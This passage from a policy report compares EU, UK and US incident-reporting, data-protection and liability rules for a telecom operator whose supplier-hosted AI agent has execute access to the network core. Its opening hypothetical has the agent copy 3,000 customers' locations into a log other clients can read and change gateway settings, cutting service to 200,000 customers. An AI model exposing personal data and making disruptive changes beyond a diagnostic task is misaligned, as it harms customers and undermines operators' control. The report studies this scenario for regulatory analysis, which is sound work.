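Suppose a supplier hosts an AI agent in its own cloud and an operator gives the agent execute access to the core. While investigating a fault, the agent copies the recent locations of 3,000 customers into a log that the supplier's other clients can read. It then changes the gateway settings, and 200,000 customers lose calls and mobile data for 50 minutes. The outage totals 10 million user-minutes, well over the US threshold.

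The table lists the main reports that the same events would require in each jurisdiction. It assumes the outage is serious enough to report in the EU and the UK. The US deadlines for the data breach come from the FCC's 2023 order.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reports the outage | To the national cybersecurity authority or response team: warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice | To Ofcom, as soon as reasonably practicable | To the FCC: notice within two hours, first report within three days, final report within 30 days |
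| Operator reports the exposed data | To the national authority, within 24 hours where feasible | To the Information Commissioner, within 72 hours where feasible | To the FCC, the FBI and the Secret Service, within seven business days |
| Operator tells affected customers | Without undue delay, if harm is likely | Without undue delay, if harm is likely | Within 30 days, unless harm is unlikely |
| Supplier tells the operator | Without undue delay | Without undue delay | Mainly as the contract requires |

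The supplier may also have to report to authorities. Cloud companies and managed service providers have their own reporting duties under NIS2, so two companies could report the same event separately. If the agent counted as high-risk after December 2027, its provider would also have to report serious incidents under the AI Act. For critical infrastructure, the Act defines these as serious and irreversible disruptions, so a 50-minute outage that engineers reversed might not qualify.

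In all three jurisdictions, the operator answers to the telecom regulator because it runs the network. It cannot pass that duty to the supplier by contract, although the contract can let it recover some of the cost. The division of responsibility among the companies is less clear. If the supplier had replaced the agent's language model the night before, each company could argue that another made the decisive mistake, because the operator chose the agent's permissions, the supplier chose the new model, and a third company trained it.

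Responsibility for the exposed data is also uncertain. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles data on the operator's behalf is a processor and must follow the operator's instructions. A supplier that decides for itself why and how to use the data takes on the legal responsibilities of a controller. But nobody at the supplier chose to copy the 3,000 locations. If the operator's instruction was to use any relevant data to find the fault, the agent arguably followed it. A written list of the data fields the agent may use would make this much easier to decide.

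If a supplier notices a breach first, European data protection authorities generally count the reporting deadline from when the supplier informs the operator, so a slow supplier delays the report. The logs are also in the supplier's cloud. Before granting execute access, an operator therefore needs a contract that gives it the complete logs, notice of incidents within hours, advance notice of model changes, and the right to disconnect the agent at any time.

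Customers may be able to claim directly against the supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence. Someone injured because an emergency call failed might have a claim, but they would have to prove the defect and that it caused the injury. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or a breach of privacy alone, so a shop that lost an hour of card payments would have to rely on its contract with the operator or on national law.

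### Whether telecom needs its own AI rules

The case for specific rules rests on gaps in the existing ones. General duties require an operator to manage risk but don't specify how much evidence it needs before it lets an agent change the core. The Commission's draft would exclude network optimisers from the high-risk category regardless of their access, and the NWDAF tests don't cover the model's behaviour. Operators may also invest too little in prevention, because much of the harm from an outage falls on customers, businesses and emergency services. Under a specific rule, regulators could require operators to have a tested rollback before an accident happens.

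Opponents argue that detailed rules become outdated. TechSpot reports that the FCC's majority made this argument when it rescinded the CALEA ruling, warning that operators would follow fixed checklists while attackers changed tactics. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), three industry associations said that prescriptive rules had made it harder to keep networks safe. They were discussing network security in general, but the concern is greater for AI agents, which change faster than routers. For example, a rule written in 2024 might have required prompt injection filters that later tests showed were easy to evade.

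Salt Typhoon weakens the argument for relying on voluntary measures, because properly enforcing a basic security checklist would have closed some of the known flaws the attackers used. The associations also have an interest in lighter regulation.

A better objection is that the duty should not depend on whether the software is AI. Conventional software caused both the 2019 route leak and Cloudflare's leak in January 2026. A rule that covered only AI would have missed both and would encourage suppliers to argue about whether their product counts as AI. Regulators could instead base the duty on execute access and the number of customers a change could affect. Any software able to disrupt service across a region would then need enforced limits, an independent way to stop it, and a rollback that the operator has tested. An agent that only reads alarms would face lighter security rules but would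 still have to comply with privacy law.
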